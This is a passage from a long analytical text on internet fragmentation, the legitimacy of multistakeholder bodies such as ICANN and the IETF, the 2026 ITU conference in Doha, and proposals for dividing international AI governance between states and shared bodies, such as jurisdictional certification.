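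The Censys figures were misleading. The number of Iranian addresses that replied fell from about 935,000 to roughly 10,000, as expected, but after each shutdown it rose to about 3.4 million, more than three times the normal number. Some 89% of these gave an empty reply on a single port, one of the numbered channels that computers use for different services. When the researchers queried every address in 20 of the affected blocks, replies came even from addresses that cannot belong to any device, because equipment at Iran's gateway was producing them.

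Their method has limits. Many addresses have no machine behind them, so the 10.5% is a minimum for reachable blocks, not an estimate of how many Iranians were online. Their measurements could not cover the domestic network at all. Measuring from inside Iran would solve some of these problems, but IODA warns that the authorities would treat it as sedition.

Filtering that targets particular sites is harder to spot. Researchers can look for it with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide set of small measuring devices that volunteers connect to their own networks. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) examined lookups of 50 popular domain names and found strong signs that 17 were blocked in at least one country. Ukraine and Latvia had both formally banned one of the names, but only 18% of the devices in Ukraine and 37% in Latvia received false answers. A legal ban therefore does not always block a site for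 everyone in a country, and results from only a few devices are weak evidence about a whole country.

### Attempts to change the shared layer

A state that wanted full control over domain names could set up its own root. In 2017 Russia's Security Council proposed a separate system for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, to be ready by August 2018, but the five countries have never adopted one. Even Russia's national directory is mainly a copy of the shared system, and officials can delete names from that copy.

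ICANN also removed one of the better reasons to leave the shared root. Before 2010 the root had no country domains in non-Latin scripts, and Chinese providers were already resolving Chinese-character endings that did not exist elsewhere. In 2010 ICANN admitted .рф for Russia and .中国 for China, and the Chinese names became usable worldwide. Private alternatives to the root have done no better than state ones. Several companies sell domain names recorded on blockchains, but most browsers cannot open them without extra software.

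In September 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, with two Chinese mobile operators and a government ministry, asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a new design for the internet's basic protocol. They argued the existing protocol could not serve holographic calls, remote surgery or satellite networks, which need guaranteed delivery times and more flexible addresses. Critics suspected the design would also give operators, and the states behind them, finer control over who could connect.

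The IETF replied in March 2020 that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet these needs, and that replacing them entirely with a top-down design would do harm. Several European governments also objected, and the ITU did not take up the proposal. Approval would probably have changed little, because ITU standards of this kind are voluntary and anyone who adopted New IP would still have needed the old protocol to reach everyone else.

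IPv6 shows how strong that obstacle is. It had the IETF's full support and solved a shortage of addresses, yet more than 25 years after its publication it carries only about half of the traffic Google receives. In *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, a review of Mueller's book, Hill credits Mueller with explaining this delay by network effects. New IP offered most users no benefit as clear as more addresses.

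### Private companies and the claim about AI networks

Drake and colleagues' examples of commercial fragmentation include social networks that close their users' content to outsiders and films that play only in some countries. Companies can also cut off users for political reasons. *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2023) documented that after the invasion, Russians lost access both to sites their government blocked and to foreign sites that refused visitors from Russia.

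A newer argument, made in an opinion article on CircleID, is that AI companies are leaving the shared system altogether. The article says the largest companies move their traffic onto cables they own and use their own software, not public routing, to direct each request to whichever data centre has spare chips. It predicts that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, will communicate through closed "semantic addressing" that needs no domain names, which would leave ICANN with little to govern.

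The private cables are well documented. Google and Meta have invested heavily in undersea lines, and outsiders cannot observe what travels between a company's own data centres. But these companies are still networks in Mueller's sense, because they hold addresses from the regional registries and announce routes to other networks. A company usually chooses a data centre after the user's request has reached it, so this choice does not replace the address that brought the request there.

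The claim about closed addressing is a forecast, and the article names no company that has built such a system. Measurements of AI services suggest otherwise. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) reports how more than 59,000 Russian resolvers answered queries for AI sites over two weeks in April 2024. It found no nationwide blocking, but the large provider TransTeleCom and a university network consistently blocked the site of Llama, Meta's AI model. Rostelecom and other big providers returned its correct address. This kind of test cannot detect Roskomnadzor's filtering boxes, so a correct answer does not prove that users could open the site, but it does show that the site depended on the public naming system. Iran's approved list is similar evidence, because the authorities could let ChatGPT through only if they could recognise its traffic at the gateway.

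Both cases concern people visiting websites, and agents might come to work differently. So far, the published protocols for connecting agents from different companies mostly use ordinary web addresses. A company could stop using domain names inside its own systems without affecting anyone else, but an agent that has to find an unfamiliar service needs a directory that both sides use.

The same article predicts that addresses moving between satellites and data centres will defeat the registries' regional rules. Companies have long announced one address from many places, as the root servers do. ArvanCloud, an Iranian hosting company, stayed visible during the 2026 shutdown because nearly all routes to it ran through sites abroad. The registries' regional rules are under strain, but AFRINIC's dispute with Cloud Innovation was about leased addresses and did not involve AI.

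### Which layers have split

All three countries still share the root zone, the number registries and the basic protocols. The main incompatibility at this level, between IPv4 and IPv6, came from engineers trying to improve the internet, and most users never notice it.

Domain name lookup has partly fragmented. A user in Russia or China and a user in Germany can request the same site and get different answers, although a VPN often removes the difference. The physical links are intact, but a state with one main gateway can close its own for months.

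The internet has fragmented most clearly in access to apps and content and in the rules on where companies keep data. Democracies have contributed to this, including India with its app ban and the European Union with its ban on Russian state media. In CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026), law professor Joanna Kulesza rejects the picture of a "splinternet" and instead describes legal, security and technical rules that overlap unevenly.

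Mueller's prediction has therefore held for the protocols. One reason is network effects, and another is that filtering gives governments most of the control they want while they lose much less than they would by leaving the shared layer. A government that could not filter might find a separate root more attractive. The shared layer's survival also did little for the people behind the filters. Throughout spring 2026, .ir was in the root zone and most of Iran's addresses nominally had working routes, while nearly all Iranians were cut off from the rest of the world.

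## 2014 to 2026: the dispute over whom multistakeholder bodies represent

Filtering gave governments power over internet users in their own countries but no say in the root zone or the rules for domain names. Many governments still denied that ICANN and similar bodies had any right to decide these matters for the whole world. Supporters of those bodies found their best answer to this objection in April 2014 at NETmundial, a conference Brazil hosted in São Paulo.

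### Four microphones in São Paulo

President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil called the 2014 NETmundial conference after learning that the NSA had spied on her communications. The organisers collected more than 180 written contributions, published a draft and received over 1,300 comments on it. About 1,480 people from 97 countries took part. The hall had four microphones, one each for governments, business, civil society, and engineers and academics. The chair called on the four lines in turn and gave every speaker two minutes, ministers included. At most UN conferences, governments speak first and other groups get whatever time is left.

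After two days the participants adopted a statement without a vote. The Tunis Agenda of 2005 had assigned governments, companies and civil society their "respective roles", and the São Paulo statement added that people should interpret these roles flexibly, depending on the subject. Many supporters of the multistakeholder model regard the meeting as its high point, because governments helped write the text on equal terms with everyone else.

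Russia and Cuba objected to the statement, and India withheld its endorsement. Civil society groups thought its language on surveillance was too weak and regretted that it left net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike) for later discussion. The statement was not binding, which made equality easier for governments to accept.

An attempt to build on the conference failed over representation. Later in 2014, ICANN, the World Economic Forum and Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, launched the NETmundial Initiative and proposed permanent seats for themselves on its council. The Internet Society refused to join, and the initiative lapsed in 2016. A second NETmundial in 2024 produced guidelines that advise organisers of multistakeholder meetings to take account of unequal power among participants.

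### Three grounds for a right to make rules

Legitimacy is the belief, or the justified claim, that a body has the right to make its rules. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on the participation of the people affected and legitimacy based on good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third basis, the quality of the procedures in between. An institution can be strong on one basis and weak on another. A central bank, for example, lets few people take part in setting interest rates, but it asks the public to accept its decisions because it follows published rules and keeps prices stable.

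### Who takes part

Anyone may attend ICANN's meetings for free, in person or online. The meeting in Seville in June 2026 drew more than 1,300 people from 124 countries and territories, with almost 550 joining remotely, according to eco's *ICANN86 Readout* (2026). eco, an association of internet companies, organised the follow-up event with ICANN, so it has reason to present the meeting well, but nobody disputes that anyone could attend.

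Lu Heng argues that attendance figures prove little about whom multistakeholder bodies represent. In *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* (CircleID, July 2026), he distinguishes a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, from a principal, who authorises it, and accuses multistakeholder bodies of confusing the two. ICANN's March 2026 meeting had 2,195 participants, 1,517 of them in person, but the average session had 47 people in the room. A conference of the Asia-Pacific address registry, whose region has more than half the world's population, had 451 people in person. ICANN's advisory committee for individual internet users has 15 members, who cannot represent billions of people.

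Lu has a large stake in the question, since his company Cloud Innovation is still in court with AFRINIC and he is chief executive of its affiliate Larus. He wants binding decisions to depend on the accountability of network operators, which would probably strengthen companies that hold many addresses. But his figures come from the organisations' own reports, and his objection would be just as good coming from someone else. The "global multistakeholder community" to which the United States handed its role has no membership list and has never voted on anything.

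The IETF replies that it does not count people. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), Pete Resnick, an experienced participant, explained that a working group reaches rough consensus when it has dealt with every technical objection, even if it has not satisfied everyone who raised one. A group with a hundred people in favour and five against may therefore lack consensus if the five have found a real fault. This protects the IETF from a company that sends fifty employees to a meeting. The method works best when engineers can test who is right, and much less well when the dispute is over money or rights.

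Lu's argument overlooks a sense in which the companies that run and sell generic domains have authorised ICANN, by signing contracts with it. Domain buyers have had less choice, because since 1999 anyone who registers a name under .com or another generic domain has had to accept ICANN's dispute policy, which lets a private panel transfer the name to a trademark owner. Buyers can still go to court or choose a country-code domain with different rules, but they had no vote on the policy. ICANN's one attempt to let ordinary users elect directors ended after the 2000 election.

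### The cost of taking part

Open participation in ICANN and the IETF helps only people who have the money and time to take part. ICANN meets in person three times a year, on different continents, and does most of its work between meetings, on calls and mailing lists and mainly in English. The IETF charges several hundred dollars to attend each meeting in person. A large company can pay an employee to follow one working group for years, while a volunteer from a charity has to fit it around another job.

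ICANN counted more than 26,000 working hours, 33,000 emails and 600 meetings and calls in the IANA transition. Few people could have followed all of this without an employer's support.

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan, Khare and colleagues, 2021) combined 2.4 million emails with records of 8,711 RFCs, the IETF's published documents, and 4,512 of their authors. Most authors worked in North America or Europe, although the North American share had fallen over time, and very few worked in Africa or South America. Anyone could join the mailing lists, so formal exclusion cannot explain the difference. The more likely causes are money, language and the location of the companies that build network equipment.

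The organisations have tried to widen participation. ICANN pays travel costs for some newcomers, interprets its main sessions into several languages and requires its board to include at least one and at most five directors from each of its five world regions. The IETF waives the fee for remote participants who cannot pay. These measures bring more people in, but they do not give a newcomer the time or contacts of someone who has worked on a subject for twenty years. Many governments of poorer countries face the same difficulty at the United Nations, where a small delegation cannot attend every parallel negotiation.

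### Whether the procedures are fair

Multistakeholder bodies compare well with most treaty negotiations on procedure. ICANN publishes its drafts, invites comments and records its working groups' calls. People it has harmed can request an independent review. Anyone can read the IETF's mailing lists and appeal its decisions.

Critics reply that open procedures can still favour some participants. Four groups choose most members of ICANN's council for generic domains. Three represent businesses (registries, domain sellers and commercial users), and the fourth represents non-commercial users. Nearly all of ICANN's income comes from fees on domain registrations, so it depends financially on the industry whose contracts it writes. ICANN's supporters answer that the businesses often want opposite things. Domain sellers want cheap and simple registration, while trademark owners want checks on buyers.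 These opposed interests make it harder for one company to dominate, but they do little for people whose interests none of the companies represent.

The most detailed study of power in the IANA transition is Nicola Palladino and Mauro Santaniello's 2021 book, *Legitimacy, Power, and Inequalities in the Multistakeholder Internet Governance*. They treated the transition as a test case because its organisers had presented it as a decision by the whole global community. They examined who helped write the plan and whose interests it served, and judged the process on its participation, procedure and results. They concluded that the process reproduced existing inequalities. Established participants, many from the American and European internet industry, had the most influence, and the language of multistakeholder equality helped make the outcome look like everyone's choice.

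The transition's history partly supports this conclusion. The community groups dropped their proposal for legal membership of ICANN when the board objected, though they still won the power to remove the board. Because the United States had ruled out an intergovernmental successor, states that wanted one could only help design something else. But a study of a single process cannot show whether other participants would have written a better plan, or whether a treaty conference would have been more equal.

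### Whether the results are good

Defenders of these arrangements can easily point to results. The shared root of the domain name system has kept working through wars, sanctions and the end of American supervision, and most users have never needed to think about it. They add that the internet grew from a research network to billions of users under these arrangements.

The record is weaker on how benefits are distributed. In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains at $185,000 each and received 1,930, of which 911 came from North America, 675 from Europe, 24 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 17 from Africa. ICANN offered to cut the fee to $47,000 for applicants in need, but only three applied for the reduction and one qualified. For the round planned for 2026, it set a fee of $227,000 and promised qualified applicants a reduction of at least 75%.

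The low African figure shows that an open invitation can produce very unequal results. It does not prove that ICANN's rules were unfair, since a new domain is a risky investment and African demand for one may have been small. Multistakeholder bodies can also be slow, as ICANN was in replacing its temporary privacy rules.

### What ICANN's participants believe

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), by the political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte, draws on interviews with 467 people from ICANN's board, staff and community, who answered a fixed set of questions and could explain their answers. Their confidence in ICANN was moderately high on average. It was highest among those closest to the centre, such as directors and staff, and lower among those further out.

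A second article from the same survey, *Inequality and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2022), reported that many respondents thought men, fluent English speakers and people from North America and Europe had more influence than others, and that many considered this a problem. Yet those who saw more inequality were mostly no less confident in ICANN than the rest.

Participants may value ICANN for other reasons, such as its technical results, and regard inequality as a fault it can correct. It is also possible that the people who minded the inequality most had already left or had never joined. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it covered only people who were taking part. It is good evidence that ICANN's own community is not about to abandon it, but little evidence of the views of the billions of internet users who have never heard of ICANN, or of governments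 that would prefer another system.

### The case for deciding by states

Governments that favour intergovernmental control cite the Tunis Agenda's paragraph on sovereign rights as a basis for their authority, and they can claim to act for whole populations, including people who have never been online. Each state has one vote in the ITU, so Africa's 54 countries hold more than a quarter of the 194 votes. In ICANN, governments mainly give advice.

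Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator who defends the multistakeholder model, associates the demand for government control "especially" with authoritarian countries. He was introducing a panel at a forum that ICANN organised with Taiwan's domain registry (Mok, 2026, *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?*). He attributes the model to good timing, because governments knew little about the internet, today's technology giants were small or did not exist, and the United States had the "generosity and foresight" to let go. He overstates American generosity, since the United States took 18 years to keep its 1998 promise and did so under pressure.

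Democracies have also wanted an intergovernmental body. In 2011 India proposed a UN committee of 50 states to oversee internet policy. It changed its position in June 2015, when its communications minister told an ICANN meeting that India supported the multistakeholder approach. By then, India's large technology industry gave it an important reason to prefer a system in which companies have a voice.

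Giving each state one vote also creates problems of representation. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. Many governments have not won a free election, and the officials who speak for a country usually come from its communications ministry, whose interests may differ from those of the country's internet users. Iran's government still has the same vote as any other member after its internet shutdowns in 2026. Defenders of intergovernmental control can fairly answer that an unelected company represents Iranians no better. But an Iranian activist can speak at an ICANN meeting, whereas only the government speaks for Iran at the ITU.

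States also exclude others from discussions that concern them. In January 2026 an ITU working group on internet policy considered topics for its future consultations. The RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, notes in *23rd Meeting of ITU Council Working Group* (2026) that only member states may take part in these consultations.

### The Forum and the World Summit review

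The Internet Governance Forum has met every year since 2006 and is open to everyone. An advisory group drawn from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community helps plan its programme. The forum depends on voluntary donations. Critics call it a talking shop because it cannot make binding decisions. Supporters reply that officials and activists speak more freely when nobody has to defend a negotiating position. The forum's openness also depends on the host country. In 2024 it met in Riyadh, although Saudi courts had imprisoned people for posts on social media.

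The United Nations had renewed the Forum's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, so its future depended on the General Assembly's review of the World Summit, known as WSIS+20. Consultations took place before the final negotiations at the Forum's meeting in Norway, a UN event in Geneva and ICANN's annual meeting, according to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain. The Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025. Afnic reports that many disagreements remained but that no state called for a vote.

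The document made the Forum permanent. It also recognised multistakeholder processes and kept the technical community as a separate group, according to *UN General Assembly marks the end of the Internet Governance Year 2025* by DENIC, Germany's domain registry. DENIC had lobbied for these results through a coalition of technical organisations. It praised the two diplomats in charge for an open drafting process, which it considered a clear improvement on the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement that states negotiated in 2024.

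Governments still negotiated and adopted the text, so engineers and activists had less power at the review than they had in São Paulo. Global Partners Digital (2025), a London digital rights organisation that took part in the process, observed that the final talks narrowed to a few long-standing questions and that the document does not try to resolve all of them. Supporters of ICANN could welcome the text's support for its model, while states that wanted more control kept the Tunis Agenda's language on sovereignty.

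The Internet Society, which depends heavily on income from .org and has a strong interest in the current system, was more enthusiastic. A post on its site, *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, called the Forum the most open and inclusive in UN history. Four months later, the Society's policy director was more cautious, writing in *From Commitments to Practice* (Gahnberg, 2026) that plans, measurements and institutional reforms would determine whether the commitments had any effect. Permanent status frees the Forum from campaigning for its survival every few years but gives it no new powers. Its next meeting is due in Nairobi in mid-December 2026.

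### Doha, November 2026

The ITU's members had their own chance to respond to the review at their plenipotentiary conference, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference takes place every four years. It sets the agency's budget and programme, elects its leaders and can amend its founding treaties. Before the 2026 conference, the ITU's Council examined which of the agency's resolutions might need changes after the review, according to the ITU.

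Only states could vote at the ITU's 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that companies and organisations like the Society attend as observers, generally do not chair meetings and have few chances to speak in the main sessions. The Society therefore had less influence in Doha than governments have in ICANN, where their agreed advice carries formal weight.

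The paper opposed any larger ITU role in domain names, internet standards or network design. It argued that existing bodies already did this work well and that government control over routing and addresses could fragment the internet. This argument is partly self-interested, since the Society supports the IETF, which competes with the ITU in writing standards. It is also consistent with the failure of New IP, a Chinese-backed protocol, to attract support at the ITU. Governments that want change can reply that the judgement that the system works well comes from those who already run it.

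Proposals to the ITU's meeting in Doha covered internet addresses, the security of the domain name system and what networks pay each other to carry traffic, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Members also disagreed over the telecommunications treaty that had divided the ITU in Dubai in 2012. Some wanted to renegotiate it, while others wanted to end the long-running review of its text. Two days before the meeting opened, African countries submitted an amendment to the rules for that review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society opposed a new treaty conference because it feared a repeat of the Dubai split.

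Unlike the Dubai conference, the Doha conference ended in consensus. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's collected decisions. The announced priorities included affordable access, stronger submarine cables, help after disasters and international standards for AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). None of these priorities gives the ITU control of names or numbers.

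The elections also went well for the United States, which has long opposed such control. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American secretary-general, won a second term unopposed with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In 2022 she had defeated a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. Russia received 72 votes in the election for the ITU's Council and won no seat, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). These votes probably reflect the war in Ukraine as much as members' views of the internet, so they are weak evidence that most members are content with ICANN.

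The ITU did not mention in its closing announcement how members had settled the disputed internet proposals. It posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but CircleID found that only authorised users could open them. The Internet Society had expected no changes to the ITU's founding treaties. If it was right, any new text on the internet is in resolutions, which direct the ITU's own work and cannot bind ICANN or the regional registries.

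## 2017 to 2025: proposals to divide AI governance between states and international bodies

While governments were still arguing about ICANN, researchers began to ask how states and shared bodies might divide authority over AI. One of the first proposals was *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, published in 2017 by Virgilio Almeida and Urs Gasser, which adapted the internet's layers to AI. Almeida, a Brazilian computer scientist, knew the ICANN dispute well, having chaired the NETmundial conference in São Paulo. Gasser directed an internet research centre at Harvard University.

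### Layers for AI

Gasser and Almeida placed three layers between society and AI systems. The technical layer, at the bottom, covers data, standards and ways of holding people to account for what algorithms do. The ethical layer contains principles, such as respect for human rights, that apply to every use of AI. The social and legal layer, at the top, is made up of laws and the institutions that apply them. Gasser and Almeida expected standards and principles to come first and national legislation to follow as particular uses matured. Under this plan, engineers and international bodies could share the two lower layers, while states would make and enforce the laws.

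The analogy's weakness is that the internet's layers describe how machines work, while Gasser and Almeida's layers describe kinds of rules. A website must follow the underlying protocols to reach its readers, but a company's AI system will run as before if the company ignores an ethical principle. Gasser and Almeida could fairly reply that their layers are a way of sorting problems, and that a country can adopt a common testing standard without accepting anyone else's laws. Their model would require so little of a powerful state that the state would have little reason to reject it.

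### One institution or many

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the 2019 G7 summit of rich democracies, and the talks moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger group of mostly rich countries. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) looked at earlier treaties and agencies to see whether one global institution would work better than many.

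The arguments for a single institution were that it could be more powerful than several separate bodies and would cost less. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No body of that strength oversees environmental treaties, and they have contradicted one another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and states took nearly thirty years to correct this. Separate bodies cost more because each needs its own experts and holds its own meetings, and poorer states and charities cannot attend them all.

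One argument against centralising AI governance was that large groups of countries are slow to reach agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. A single institution is also an easier target for lobbyists, and if it fails, everything it handles fails with it. Wide membership also tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

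Having many institutions lets states and campaigners choose where to take an issue, with both good and bad results. Rich countries moved the protection of patents and copyright from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines won their ban by leaving a stalled forum and starting a new one.

Cihon and colleagues treated internet governance as an example of weak, scattered authority, because the Internet Governance Forum cannot even consolidate principles. The regional internet registries, however, offer some evidence in favor of dividing authority. When AFRINIC lost its board in 2022, the other four registries carried on as before, which a single worldwide registry without a board could not have done.

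The three researchers recommended watching the existing bodies for contradictions, cooperation and gaps before building a new one. They thought a badly designed central institution would be worse than fragmentation because it would block better attempts. They acknowledged that waiting also has a drawback, since the leading developers can establish their own practices as the norm while negotiators talk.

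They acknowledged that the countries that lead in AI are among the most hostile to global regulation, and that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund became strong with American support. They suggested dividing a subject into several small agreements, so that a powerful state could sign some and refuse others. This makes cooperation less demanding, but it doesn't give the state a reason to cooperate.

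### Four bodies for advanced AI

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led to more ambitious plans. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed the jobs that international bodies might do and grouped them into four institutional models.

| Body | Task | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Report what experts agree on about benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to draw on, and political pressure from governments |
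| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency | AI changes faster than standards, and states may not join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Sharing useful AI may also spread dangerous abilities |
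| AI Safety Project | Gather researchers to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may withhold their models, and safety staff may leave them |

Only the governance organisation would affect a state's own rules. In its mildest form, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris agreement. A stricter version would audit their laws, and the strictest would inspect large data centres. Under the first two versions, national regulators would keep the power to license and punish companies. Ho and colleagues borrowed mostly from climate, aviation and nuclear bodies, but said the organisation could be multistakeholder instead of intergovernmental.

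They gave several reasons why a country might join. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering, follow its standards because they think the standards serve their interests. Members of an AI body could also offer access to advanced models or computing power in return for participation, and refuse imports from countries outside it.

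These rewards would attract countries that lack advanced AI, but not the United States and the other states whose restraint matters most, because they already have it. Ho and colleagues answered that even rivals could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems, and that large training runs need so much computing power that inspectors might be able to detect them. They also cited estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If so, detection becomes harder over time, and access to any particular model becomes less valuable as a reward.

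Several of the paper's contributors worked for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that any such organisation would regulate. They acknowledged the uncertainties and said they were not claiming that the four bodies they proposed were the best arrangement.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out the most detailed plan for dividing authority between states and a shared body. Under this plan, called jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries' oversight of AI, and each country would regulate its own companies. The plan would not cover systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

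The proposal's main model was aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have similar policies. Governments therefore take the audits seriously.

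1. *National licences.* Each country licenses the training and release of large models, the companies that make them, and the data centres they use. As possible thresholds, Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 arithmetic operations for a training run and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Regulators would have to adjust the first figure as training methods became more efficient.

2. *Minimum standards.* The IAIO works with companies and national regulators to write the standards that every country's rules must meet.

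3. *Audit.* The IAIO examines whether a country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator enforces them. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short account from the research centre where some of the team worked, lists lax rules and failure to enforce them as grounds for refusing a certificate. A country without the necessary experts can ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, but it still has to impose any penalties itself.

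4. *Import controls.* Certified countries pass laws that keep out products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.

5. *Export controls.* They can also refuse to sell specialised chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries.

6. *Enforcement as a condition.* In the stronger version of the plan, a country must adopt these trade controls to receive a certificate.

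The last step addresses a common problem with sanctions. Each government loses business when it cuts off trade to punish another, so it would rather leave the punishing to others. Under the stronger version, a government that went on trading would lose its own certificate. But if a very large market left, the remaining members would have to choose between their certificates and trade with that market, and Trager and colleagues admitted that the arrangement might then collapse. They argued that WTO law would allow the controls because it permits measures that protect safety or national security, as long as those measures aren't disguised protectionism.

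### A model trained in Canada

Suppose Canada and Brazil have certificates and a third country does not. A company in Toronto wants to train a large model and offer it in Brazil and the third country.

1. *Training.* The company and its data centre both hold Canadian licences. Before training starts, the company tells the Canadian regulator which data, hardware and methods it will use, and the regulator can later check that the work ran on the declared hardware. *Authority here is national:* the IAIO never sees the model.

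2. *Release.* The company or an outside tester assesses what harm the model could do. The regulator then sets conditions, such as security measures to stop anyone copying the weights.

3. *Sale in Brazil.* Brazil's law admits AI from certified countries, so its regulator only has to confirm that Canada has a certificate. *Here Brazil relies on the shared body* instead of repeating the Canadian review. It can still apply its own consumer law, and it could demand extra safety measures, as many countries do of foreign airlines.

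4. *Sale in the uncertified country.* The import controls don't affect this sale, because they restrict what comes out of uncertified countries. Canada's export controls might. They could stop the company from sending a copy of the weights, and perhaps from selling access over the internet, depending on how Canada had written them.

5. *Products sold in the other direction.* A manufacturer in the uncertified country designs medical equipment with a model trained there, and both Brazil and Canada refuse the equipment. If the manufacturer had adapted the Canadian model instead, the answer would be less clear. In one passage, Trager and colleagues would bar any product with an uncertified country in its supply chain, but in another they ask only where the AI was trained.

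6. *Loss of the certificate.* IAIO auditors find that the Canadian regulator has stopped enforcing its licences. Brazil then closes its market to all AI from Canada, including models from companies that broke no rules. Canadian developers therefore have a commercial reason to want a competent regulator.

Customs officers would struggle to carry out step 5, since a scanner looks the same whichever model helped to design it. Anyone who obtains the weights can also move them across a border as a file. Trager and colleagues recognised that software is harder to control than goods, but they suggested a registry of who owns specialised chips, which are physical objects.

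They also cited the record of similar schemes. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, though better aircraft presumably explain part of the drop.

### What the plan takes from ICANN, and who might refuse it

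Trager and colleagues considered three legal forms for the IAIO: a UN agency, a partnership of governments and private groups, or an independent non-profit like ICANN. They noted that critics dispute ICANN's legitimacy but that it has worked well in some respects. ICANN was also created without a treaty, which is an advantage when states are on bad terms.

The IAIO's work would differ from IANA's, though. When Ireland changed the manager of .ie, IANA checked that the interested parties had agreed and did not judge Irish policy. The IAIO would have to decide whether a country's laws were good enough, and if it decided they were not, that country's companies would lose their foreign customers. If the IAIO were a private corporation, those companies could sue it in its home country, as Cloud Innovation sued AFRINIC in Mauritius. Because it would decide who may trade, the IAIO would probably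 need the immunity that treaty organisations have.

The plan includes several concessions to powerful states. Their own regulators would examine their companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. The board could reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Companies would also face one set of minimum rules in all certified markets.

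These concessions might not be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which made the nuclear agency easier to run. On AI, as Trager and colleagues observed, the interests of powerful states diverge. Exclusion from trade is a serious threat to a country that depends on foreign markets more than they depend on it, and the United States and China are the least likely to be in that position. To address this, the proposal would begin with a smaller group and expand later. That group could adopt common rules, but if either leading country stayed out, much of the most advanced AI would be outside the system.

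### Choosing what to share

Enthusiasm for a single global AI institution had faded by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington. It judged AI's problems too varied and international politics too difficult for one body, and reported that many people now expected several overlapping institutions. This left open which tasks needed an international institution.

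Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin School, proposed four criteria:

- *Cross-border effects:* whether one country's failure harms people in others.
- *Regulatory arbitrage:* whether companies can avoid strict rules by moving to a country with lax ones.
- *Uneven capacity:* whether some governments lack the staff or knowledge to do the work alone.
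- *Interoperability:* whether systems in different countries have to work together.

They applied the criteria to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international work in five: supervising companies that rent out computing power, marking the origin of images and other content, testing models, monitoring incidents, and managing risk. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, records of where training data came from, chip distribution, and bias reduction. In these four areas, governments should act nationally or cooperate less closely, according to *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the paper's partner organisations.

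The internet's root zone would qualify mainly because of interoperability. The other three criteria matter more for several of the AI tasks. A laboratory in one country can test a model without using another country's methods, but if it fails to identify a dangerous model, that model can harm people anywhere.

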